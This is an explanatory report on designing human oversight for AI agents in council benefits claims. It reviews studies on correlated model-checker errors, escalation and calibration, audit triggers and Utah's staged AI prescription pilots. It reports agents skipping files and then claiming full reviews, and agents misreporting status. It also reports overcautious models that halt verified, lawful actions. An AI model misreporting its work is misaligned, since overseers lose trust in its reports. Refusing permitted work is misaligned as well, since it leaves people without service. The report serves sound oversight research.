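Designers have a good reason to leave the order of work open, because choosing the next step can go much better when earlier results are taken into account. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several specialist models share a task. After each result, a small "decision model" called Jev, which picks from a fixed list of answers and writes no text, chooses the next specialist. When Wang and colleagues withheld the specialists' results from Jev, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on one test and 9 on another. The system still has designated review points, so varying the order does not remove the checks.

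Skipped work is harder to detect than reordered work. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used agents to translate a mathematical handbook into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They warn that an agent left to work alone may secretly skip work and misreport its status. They therefore require every formula to pass a check at each stage or be listed with the reason it didn't. A council could apply the same rule to payslips by requiring the agent to extract a wage from each one or record why it hasn't.

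Another model can search an agent's record for decisions the user should know about, but current models often miss them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as a clean-up that risked deleting saved data. Eight models read the record up to the objection and tried to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. They scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

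### A reviewer who reads only the summary

The cost depends on what the officer reads. In the earlier three-step claim, the cheapest plan was one review after the assessment, at £7.50 per claim. The officer needed the documents to find every error made up to that point. Suppose the officer instead reads only the model's summary, and can still find every wrong assessment but can't tell when the software misread or ignored a document. The table compares the plans in this case, using the same error rates and costs as before.

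| Review after | Officer reads | Officer time | Corrections | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | Nothing | £0 | £0 | £16.00 | £16.00 |
| Assessment | Documents | £4 | £1.50 | £2.00 | £7.50 |
| Assessment | Summary | £4 | £0.50 | £6.00 | £10.50 |
| Recommendation | Documents | £4 | £4.40 | £0 | £8.40 |
| Recommendation | Summary | £4 | £0.10 | £14.00 | £18.10 |

Without the documents, the review after the assessment costs £10.50, because the 2% of claims with an extraction error now go through and cost £200 each. A final review with the documents costs £8.40, so it is now the better choice. It also suits an agent, which must issue a decision but may not have a separate assessment step. A final review of the summary is the worst plan, and the council would do better with no review at all. The officer can confirm only that the recommendation follows from the label,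 which catches the 1% of claims that go wrong at that step.

Reading a summary should take less time than reading a file, so £4 may be too high an estimate for the officer's time. But even at £2, the summary review after the assessment would cost £8.50, still slightly more than the final review with documents.

The £10.50 figure is also optimistic, because it is right only if the officer can recognise every wrong assessment from the model's own summary. The officer in the cleaner's case couldn't do this. If the summary exposes fewer than about 42% of the assessment errors, this review costs more than no review.

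### Why a second model is not an independent reviewer

Officers' time is expensive, so a council may prefer to have another model check the label. This works only to the extent that the second model correctly judges the cases the first gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A council that upgrades both the model and its checker may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

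The effect on a review is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each model wrongly accepts "income is unstable" for 10% of claimants with steady wages. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong for 1% of these claimants, and the second model would catch 90% of the first one's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.36, both would be wrong for 4.2%, and the second model would catch only 58%.

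Gorbett and colleagues measured that correlation between models of the same family (related models from one developer). They tested fifteen models on five sets of true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the models came from different developers.

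Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For each pair of sentences, 100 people had given their own answer, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

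k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. On the same measure, the human annotators came to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

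Newer models have the same problem, even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them rated essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been unrelated. The companies' more expensive models repeated 94.8% of the errors. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

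Some of these errors are debatable. Where several people had rated the same text, most of Jev's confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. Income labels can be debatable too, but officers would agree about the cleaner once they had seen the payslip. If both models read only her bank statement, both could easily label her income unstable.

Agreement between models can also mislead the officer. Someone who reads "two models confirm that income is unstable" may count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did. Similarly, a manager who uses one model to check another could underestimate the software's error rate. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct.

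### When model checks still help

A checker can be worth its cost even if it isn't independent. In the three-step claim, a checker that found 58% of the assessment errors would save about £5.50 per claim, before the cost of running it and dealing with false alarms. The council would lose this saving if it used the checker to replace the officer, because the remaining 42% of assessment errors would then go through.

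How much a checking model helps depends heavily on the kind of task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a checking model had accepted it. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different family. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. That kind of work includes recalculating an award from stated figures, but not deciding whether five weeks are representative.

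Lu and colleagues' result is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that mixing families hardly reduces shared errors, because the two studies tested different tasks. Lu and colleagues had models check worked solutions, where a mistake can show up in the steps, while Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same short statement. Using a model from a different family is sensible for checking a calculation, but a council shouldn't expect much from it when both models are only asked for an opinion.

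A cheap model may be a poor check on an expensive one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics step by step, the weakest of three checking models couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

As with officers, planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. Wang and colleagues inserted errors into specialists' work, and the decision model Jev flagged 91% to 95% of the corrupted cases. Yet the language models almost always repeated Jev's own confident errors. Both results can hold because a planted error needn't be one that models tend to make.

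Ordinary programs can catch errors that models share. Mei and Douglas checked numerically whether the two sides of each translated formula were equal at sample points. They combined this with a model's judgement, a separate translation back into English, and a test for empty statements. When one model judged the translations alone, 15.7% of those it accepted were wrong. Using all the checks reduced this to 4.8%, but raised the share of correct translations flagged from 17.6% to 45.1%. At that rate, a council with 950 correct claims would send about 430 of them to officers unnecessarily. A narrower program would cause fewer false alarms. In the cleaner's case, it could match bank credits to payslips and find that two weekly payslips account for the £460.

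Gorbett and colleagues propose a simple check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The council asks each model separately whether the income is stable and whether it is unstable. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, so the claim should go to an officer. In their experiments, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, depending on the data. It doesn't catch consistent mistakes, so a model that misclassifies holiday pay as fluctuation could pass the check and still be wrong.

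### Making labels checkable

If the agent's steps have no fixed order, the council can attach the review to a named output instead of a position in the sequence. It could require every claim to have fields for "earnings period" and "income stable or unstable", and a list of the documents used. The agent may fill these in at any point, but the program that sends letters must be separate from the agent and won't run until they are complete and an officer has approved any that need approval. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) treats mandatory approvals as constraints that the agent can't bypass, which an instruction in its prompt can't guarantee.

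Named fields ensure that judgements are written down, but only those the designer thought of. The unplanned note about "possible undeclared earnings" would have no field. The council could also require refusals to cite only approved fields, so that the agent has to pass any other reason to an officer. A note that the agent doesn't cite could still influence it.

Each label also needs a link to its evidence. For the cleaner, the entry would read "unstable, from five bank credits, payslips not used", and the officer could open the credits with one click. The note about the payslips matters more than the link, because the links to the bank statement would all be accurate and still not show that the payslips went unused. A program should compile the list of unused documents from the agent's activity log, instead of relying on the agent to report them.

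Sun and colleagues tested a method of this kind. It uses fixed rules to group an agent's actions with the requests and results they relate to, and keeps a reference to the original record for each one. With these groupings, seven of the eight models became better at identifying the decision the user later objected to, though their scores ranged only from 0.28 to 0.52. The method more often helped them find the right evidence. Because the readers in this test were models, the results are only indirect evidence about officers.

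Seeing the steps may not be enough for people either. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, participants could follow the AI's workflow but were still less accurate than the AI. The council should give officers the original documents, and preferably a specific question to answer from them, such as "Do the payslips explain the week with no pay?" An officer who sees only "unstable" and a button marked "approve" has to think of that question without help.

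### Does changing the label change the outcome?

An officer who finds the mistake will change "unstable" to "stable" and expect the recommendation to change too, but a language model's recommendation may stay the same.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' decisions follow from their own intermediate notes, using twelve open models and four tasks. In one task, a model marked chemistry answers by filling in a checklist and then giving a score. In each task, a fixed rule determines the outcome from the checklist or other notes. The researchers edited the notes, asked the model to decide again, and compared the new decision with the one the rule required for the edited notes.

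Before the edits, the models' decisions often matched their own notes. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the decision matched the notes both before and after the edit was around 18 to 23 percentage points lower. One large model that traced the steps of a computer program gave an answer consistent with its own trace 74% of the time, but its answers matched the trace both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It probably worked out the answer directly from the program and ignored the edited trace.

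The models were also more likely to follow an edit that made correct notes wrong than one that corrected a mistake, which is the opposite of what an officer needs. Telling the models to prioritize the notes had limited and inconsistent effects.

The most effective change was to have the model pass its notes to a program, which applied the rule in the model's place. This cut the gap to below three percentage points in most of the combinations tested. Part of the original problem was that the models found the rule hard to apply. They were open models, several of them small, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it, so current commercial models may do better. But a council has little reason to take the risk, because fixed rules determine the award from "stable" and £230, and ordinary software can apply them. If an officer corrects the label, the software will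 always use the correction when it works out the award.

If the model does write the recommendation, the council should test it on completed claims by changing one label at a time and rerunning the rest of the process. Changing labels by hand is the right test of whether officers' corrections will work, because officers also make those by hand. It is a weaker test of whether the label normally drives the decision. In *Thought Branches* (2025), hand-written edits to a model's reasoning had small effects, while replacing a passage with another the model had generated had much larger ones. The model may correct or ignore an edit that doesn't fit the surrounding text.

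To learn what normally determines the label, the council can change the evidence instead. It could add the missing thirteenth payslip, remove the holiday note, or replace the claimant's name, then have the model process the claim from the beginning. This is Arcuschin and colleagues' method, and it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons. But it needs many cases. Their 3.7-point difference came from 2,500 loan applications, far more than a small council would have the staff to prepare. Those applications were synthetic, though, so a supplier could run the same kind of test before selling the software, and the council could ask for the results.

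## Can the model decide when to call a person?

An officer can correct a label only if the claim reaches them. If the council lets the model choose which claims to send, the model has to apply the earlier threshold to its own labels. It estimates the probability that its label is right and the harm a mistake would cause, and sends the claim to an officer when that probability is below 1 − c/L. An error in either estimate can leave a claim that needs review without one.

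The model that labelled the cleaner's income "unstable" might be 99% confident in the label, in which case no officer will check her payslips. It might also be less confident but classify closing a claim over missing documents as routine paperwork. If a review costs £5 and the model estimates the harm from an error at £50 instead of £200, the confidence it needs to skip review falls from 97.5% to 90%.

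### How readily models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide when to call a person, using two models from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). They built the tasks from records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a secondary check.

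Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

The researchers compared cases with different accuracy figures in the hint to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's was about 53%, so it tended to act even when its prediction was little better than a coin toss. Two models had thresholds above 100%, which means they would probably escalate more than half of cases even if the hint gave the accuracy as 100%.

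A model's size didn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but the larger GPT-5 model was far less cautious than the smaller one (53% against 91%). A council that switched to another model from the same company could therefore have many more escalations, or almost none, without changing any rules.

The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalations to work out its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Model size didn't predict this either. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments. A council that asked a supplier only for average calibration would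 miss errors like these.

### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the models' choices. They treated a wrong action as four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should have acted only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. The table shows how often two models made the right choice when the accuracy hint was restored.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
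|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the model the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allowed longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row understates the models' ability, because nobody had told them how serious a mistake would be. But telling Qwen this hardly helped until it could also reason for longer. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight.

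Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked much better. Each example showed the Qwen model how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. With 80% accuracy and a cost ratio of 8, the error rate is 20% and the result is 1.6, so the model should escalate. After this training, the model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the researchers had left out.

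Without the hint, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic properly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% is an average over cost ratios from 2 to 50. At the extremes, almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same choice, so a made-up figure rarely causes a wrong choice. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

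In practice, nobody can give the model its true accuracy on a particular claim. The council's example has a cost ratio of 40 and a threshold of 97.5%. A model that used 80% as its accuracy on every claim would escalate them all, including the 900 with steady wages that it gets right 99% of the time. The council could measure accuracy for each type of claim and supply that figure, but a one-line program could then apply the threshold, and the model would no longer need to make the decision.

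### Do stronger models judge themselves better?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
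| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished correct solutions from failed ones. A correct solution got a higher estimate than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking for estimates during the work didn't solve the problem. The GPT and Claude agents usually became less confident as they worked, but by nearly the same amount whether they completed the task or failed it.

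Telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Gemini's and Claude's confidence estimates fell more on failed solutions than on correct ones, though the samples were too small to confirm the difference. GPT's estimates fell equally on both, so the instruction lowered its confidence without helping it distinguish failed solutions from correct ones.

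A much stronger model was also far too confident on a harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it settled nine (10.3%). This design makes overconfidence more likely, because the model chose the problems by its own estimates and would tend to pick those where it had overestimated its chances.

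Its estimates were still useful for ranking. It settled four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A council can use scores like these to send officers the lowest-scoring claims, or it can adjust the scores using past results. If claims marked "95%" are right 80% of the time, the council should read 95% as 80%.

Translation helps much less when nearly all the scores are the same. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 83% were right. A 97.5% threshold would probably let most of the wrong answers through.

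The same model did better on another task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether portraits were real photographs. They found that models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, and that the leading models released in July, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were less so. Calibration therefore has to be measured on the council's own claims, because good results on one task don't carry over to another.

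A smaller, cheaper model may be less reliable at deciding when to call a person. On two sets of computing tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

### Asking for help partway through

A model can call for help before it has an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the call as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must decide at each moment whether to stop or wait for more information. The method is called Bayesian self-escalation because the model updates B, its estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right, with each new piece of evidence. Continuing takes a little computing time and brings more evidence, while escalating carries a fixed penalty and ends the model's part in the work.

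At the last step no more evidence is coming, and the model should escalate if

B ≤ h − c/L

where h is the helper's chance of being right. This is the earlier rule for learning to defer, rearranged. If the helper is right 90% of the time, a call costs £5 and an error does £200 of harm, the threshold is 87.5%.

Before the last step, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose the model has read the cleaner's bank statement and puts B at 60%. Her payslips take almost no effort to read and may explain the week without pay, so the model should read them before it calls anyone. In Shaikh's simulation, which had forty low-effort steps, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the end and then jumped to 75%. The best rule escalated 40% of cases and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for a rule that left out the value of further evidence.

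This depends on B being accurate. Shaikh proves that if the model uses the threshold at which finishing alone costs the same as escalating, inaccurate estimates add a cost of at most L times the average gap between B and the true probability. If L is £200 and the average gap is 10 percentage points, that limit is £20 per claim, four times the cost of a review.

Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The proof alone doesn't establish this, since it only gives an upper bound on the harm. In the simulation, a poor rule also did harm, but confident errors did more. When 30% of the cases the model would get wrong produced the same signals as cases it would get right, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. No threshold can separate these two groups, because their signals are the same. The share of cases escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager might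 think the software had improved.

The helper in this work is a stronger model, not a person. Shaikh tested a simplified version with a fixed threshold, in which a small programming model could hand tasks over to a larger one from the same family. The small model alone solved 62.3% of 257 tasks. When it handed over 37% of them, the pair solved about 75% with roughly the same amount of generated text, because the small model abandoned many attempts early. But the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the small one had failed.

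Handing a case to a stronger model may be a cheap first step for a council, but it doesn't replace an officer. The stronger model reads the same file as the first, may make the same mistake and can't take responsibility for a refusal. Its review also doesn't count as human involvement under any of the laws described earlier.

### Judging the stakes

Models can judge reasonably well which mistakes are worse. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models compare questions four at a time and pick the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with a ranking from 25 people, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

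Acting on that sense is harder. When Lei and colleagues told four models to weigh the risk of each question before answering, two became much better at choosing when to decline, while the other two hardly improved. A simple hint about refusing worked better for three of the four. The researchers suggest that models have difficulty estimating harm for one case in isolation. A benefits model is in that position because it handles one claim at a time, with no others for comparison.

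*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models responded to a change in a single feature of a task. For example, an agent asked to clean up a downloads folder can either move a file to the bin or delete it permanently. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Some comparisons changed more than one feature, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models clearly differed.

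The models also asked for permission less often when they had to carry out the tasks themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but stopped to ask in only 4.2% when it carried out the same tasks with simulated tools. The rate fell for all ten models. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a council that tested its agent by asking "should you check with an officer here?" could badly overestimate how often the agent would check.

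Models can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each received a proposed action with the relevant evidence and had to decide whether to proceed. The models allowed 1.0% of the actions they should have stopped, but stopped 28.1% of those they should have allowed.

One pair of cases concerned benefits. In the first, an agent was about to send 12,400 debt notices based on averaged annual income, a method that a legal check had found unlawful, and all 30 models stopped it. In the second, the agent was about to send one notice for an overpayment of 2,840 Australian dollars. Signed checks had confirmed the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure, but 24 of the 30 models still stopped the agent.

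These results don't contradict Pochampally's. Serdar and Mertayak's models only had to decide whether to hold an action, with no task to finish, which may encourage caution. Their cases also included many that looked dangerous but weren't, so 28.1% shouldn't be expected for ordinary claims. But a model that reacts to alarming words would waste officers' time on well-documented claims and could still miss the cleaner's claim, which contains nothing alarming.

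### Triggers outside the model

The council can avoid relying on the model's judgement by setting conditions that always bring in an officer. Pochampally found that three models followed explicit written rules with balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%. Having a separate program enforce the rules is safer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an engine that suspends an agent when its plan exceeds a risk limit and waits for a person to accept or reject the plan.

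*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines both approaches in one rule. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The officer therefore still reviews every irreversible or over-limit action, even when the model is confident it will succeed.

| Trigger | Example for the council | What it misses |
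|---|---|---|
| Listed action | Refusing or closing a claim; emailing an employer | Harmful actions that nobody listed |
| Value limit | An unusually large award or reduction | Small errors repeated across many claims |
| Unfamiliar input | A courier's screenshots instead of payslips | Ordinary documents that the model misreads |
| Failed check | A payslip that the agent never opened | Errors that no rule describes |
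| Random selection | One in twenty of the remaining claims | Most individual errors |

A list of actions that require review would miss the cleaner's claim if it included "refuse" but omitted "close for missing documents". A spending limit wouldn't catch any refusal, because a refusal costs the council nothing. The limit should also apply to money that a claimant stands to lose. A program that looks for unfamiliar inputs would catch the courier's screenshots but not the warehouse worker's payslips, which look like thousands of others. For that claim, the council needs the earlier rule that compares five weeks of wages with thirteen.

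The program should take its facts from the activity log, as with the list of unused documents. The Tara Research Team, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. An agent that has skipped the cleaner's payslips may therefore report that it checked all her documents.

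Training could make models better at noticing such gaps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when they lack information and can discover the gap only by working on the task. In one common failure, the agent confidently held a wrong belief and never noticed that anything was missing. Training a mid-sized model to ask better questions improved both its requests for help and its results, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. A trained model would still need the fixed triggers for the gaps it didn't notice.

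### Random checks of unflagged claims

Every trigger except random selection depends on someone having anticipated the problem or on the model being uncertain. These triggers all miss a confident error of an unexpected kind. The only reliable way to find such errors is to check some claims that nothing has flagged.

Suppose the software handles 10,000 claims and escalates 1,000. Of the 9,000 it decides alone, it gets 90 wrong for various reasons and another 180 because it misreads holiday pay. Officers check a random tenth of the 9,000. Those 900 claims will contain about 27 errors, so even if officers catch every one, about 243 will remain uncorrected. But about 18 of the 27 will involve holiday pay. The council can then write a rule that sends every claim with holiday pay to an officer, or have the fault repaired. Either would prevent most of the errors that sampling would miss.

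Random checks also let the council translate the model's high confidence scores, because officers would otherwise see few of the claims marked "99% sure".

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves that an organisation's records are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100% among the cases it is automating now, unless it assumes something about how errors change over time. The organisation therefore has to state how fast it thinks the rate could change, and give older checks less weight accordingly. The paper also separates a model's score from permission to act on it. High scores can only be used to select a group of cases as candidates for automation, and recent random checks must support automating them.

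These checks take up some of the time that automation was meant to save. In the paper's simulations on three sets of financial data, software could decide 67% to 84% of cases, but people still had to review 24% to 46% of the total, including random checks. Checking too few cases delayed permission to automate, and checking too many eventually increased the workload.

A program outside the agent should draw the sample, so that the agent can't predict or influence which claims officers will see. The council can check some kinds of claim more often than others. It might check one in five unflagged reductions and one in twenty unflagged awards, because a wrong reduction usually does more harm. To estimate the total number of errors, it would then count each error found in a reduction as five and each error found in an award as twenty.

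## When can approval before the action give way to later checks?

If random checks show that software rarely goes wrong on some kinds of claim, a council could check those decisions afterwards instead of approving each one first. Checking every file afterwards spares claimants the wait, but officers save time only once they move to checking a sample.

The choice between checking every case before and every case after depends on how much harm a later check can undo. Let u be the share of an error's harm that it can still reverse, and d the cost of making someone wait for approval. If officers catch the same share of errors either way, the later check is better when

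d > p·s·(1 − u)·L

Later checks can replace prior approval when waiting for approval costs more than the irreversible harm it would prevent on average. Suppose the wait costs a claimant £2 and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. If 4% of awards are slightly too low, each error does £200 of harm and 90% of that harm can be reversed, prior approval would prevent an average of £0.48 of irreversible harm per award (4% × 60% × £200 × 10%), so the council should pay first and check later. If 3% of refusals are wrong, each error does £1,000 of harm and half of that can be reversed, the average is £9 per refusal, so an officer should approve refusals before they take effect.

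### Utah's staged pilots

Utah is moving in stages from approval before the action to later checks for medical prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to twelve months, with possible extensions, to learn whether the rule should change. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

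ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

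The state's own description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some respects. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription at first. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stops". These are conditions that should block a prescription or send it to a person, such as pregnancy or an age under 18. Approval beforehand then gives way to weekly reviews afterward, and later to monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

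Two earlier pilots only renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. Doctronic renews about 190 common medicines, and Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out Doctronic's stages in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and Legion's in a separate summary.

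| Pilot | Approval before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next stage, 500 patients | Weekly |
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250, now counted separately for each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly, at random |

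The state changed the requirements for Doctronic's first stage after the pilot began. Originally, all the medicines could advance to the next stage together after 250 cases in total. If only ten of those cases had involved blood thinners, physicians would have learned very little about how the AI handled blood thinners, even if it had done well on allergy tablets. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 cases, and the state must approve the move to the next stage.

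### What error-free cases prove

The earlier calculation of how many correct outputs a council needs before it stops reviewing also works in reverse: a run of correct prescriptions puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For small p, the answer is close to

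p = 3/n

After 100 patients without an error, the true error rate is below about 3%, and after 500 it is below about 0.6%. The rate could be far lower than these limits, but an error-free run alone can't establish that.

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, a run with no caught errors limits only the rate of errors the reviewer can catch, so the limit on the rate of all errors becomes 3/(n·s).

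| Cases with no error found | Limit if the reviewer sees every error | Limit if the reviewer sees 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

Adding a second physician would lower Nolla's limit after 100 patients. If each physician independently caught 60% of errors, together they would catch 84%, and the limit would be about 3.6% instead of 5%. They will often miss the same errors, though, so the real gain is smaller.

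Utah doesn't require a perfect record. On 100 patients with one prescription each, 95% agreement allows five disagreements. If all five were AI errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Legion's requirement of over 98% agreement on 250 cases allows four disagreements. If all four were AI errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

The hard stops need to be counted separately. If only five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI stopped all five, it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant patients. The state says that independent auditors will also stress-test the safeguards. They could test the AI on 300 invented pregnant patients. If it stopped all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to 1% for similar patients. But real patients may mention a pregnancy less clearly, or not know they are pregnant.

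### Agreement between the AI and its reviewers

Physicians can agree with the AI and both be wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that some of Doctronic's medicines, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. It quotes medical researchers who found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Under the agreement, the AI asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests. A reviewing physician who reads only that conversation has no more evidence than the AI, so 250 cases of physicians agreeing with the AI would reveal little about errors that a blood test would expose.

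Disagreement is also a poor measure of error, because two different treatments can both be acceptable. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but if two good doctors agree on 96% of cases, even a perfect AI would be unlikely to reach 98%. The slides also describe the system as generally overcautious. A single agreement rate could hide this, since it would count wrongly refusing a renewal the same as wrongly granting one. Doctronic's agreement sensibly requires the company to report the two kinds of error separately.

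The early results show how slowly useful evidence builds up. Nonalgorithmic reports figures that Doctronic gave the state and journalists obtained. From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about three per medicine on average. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, two physicians both disagreed with the AI about safety. That would be 2.2% of 600 renewals but 0.6% of 2,317, so the disagreement rate depends heavily on how many renewals were reviewed.

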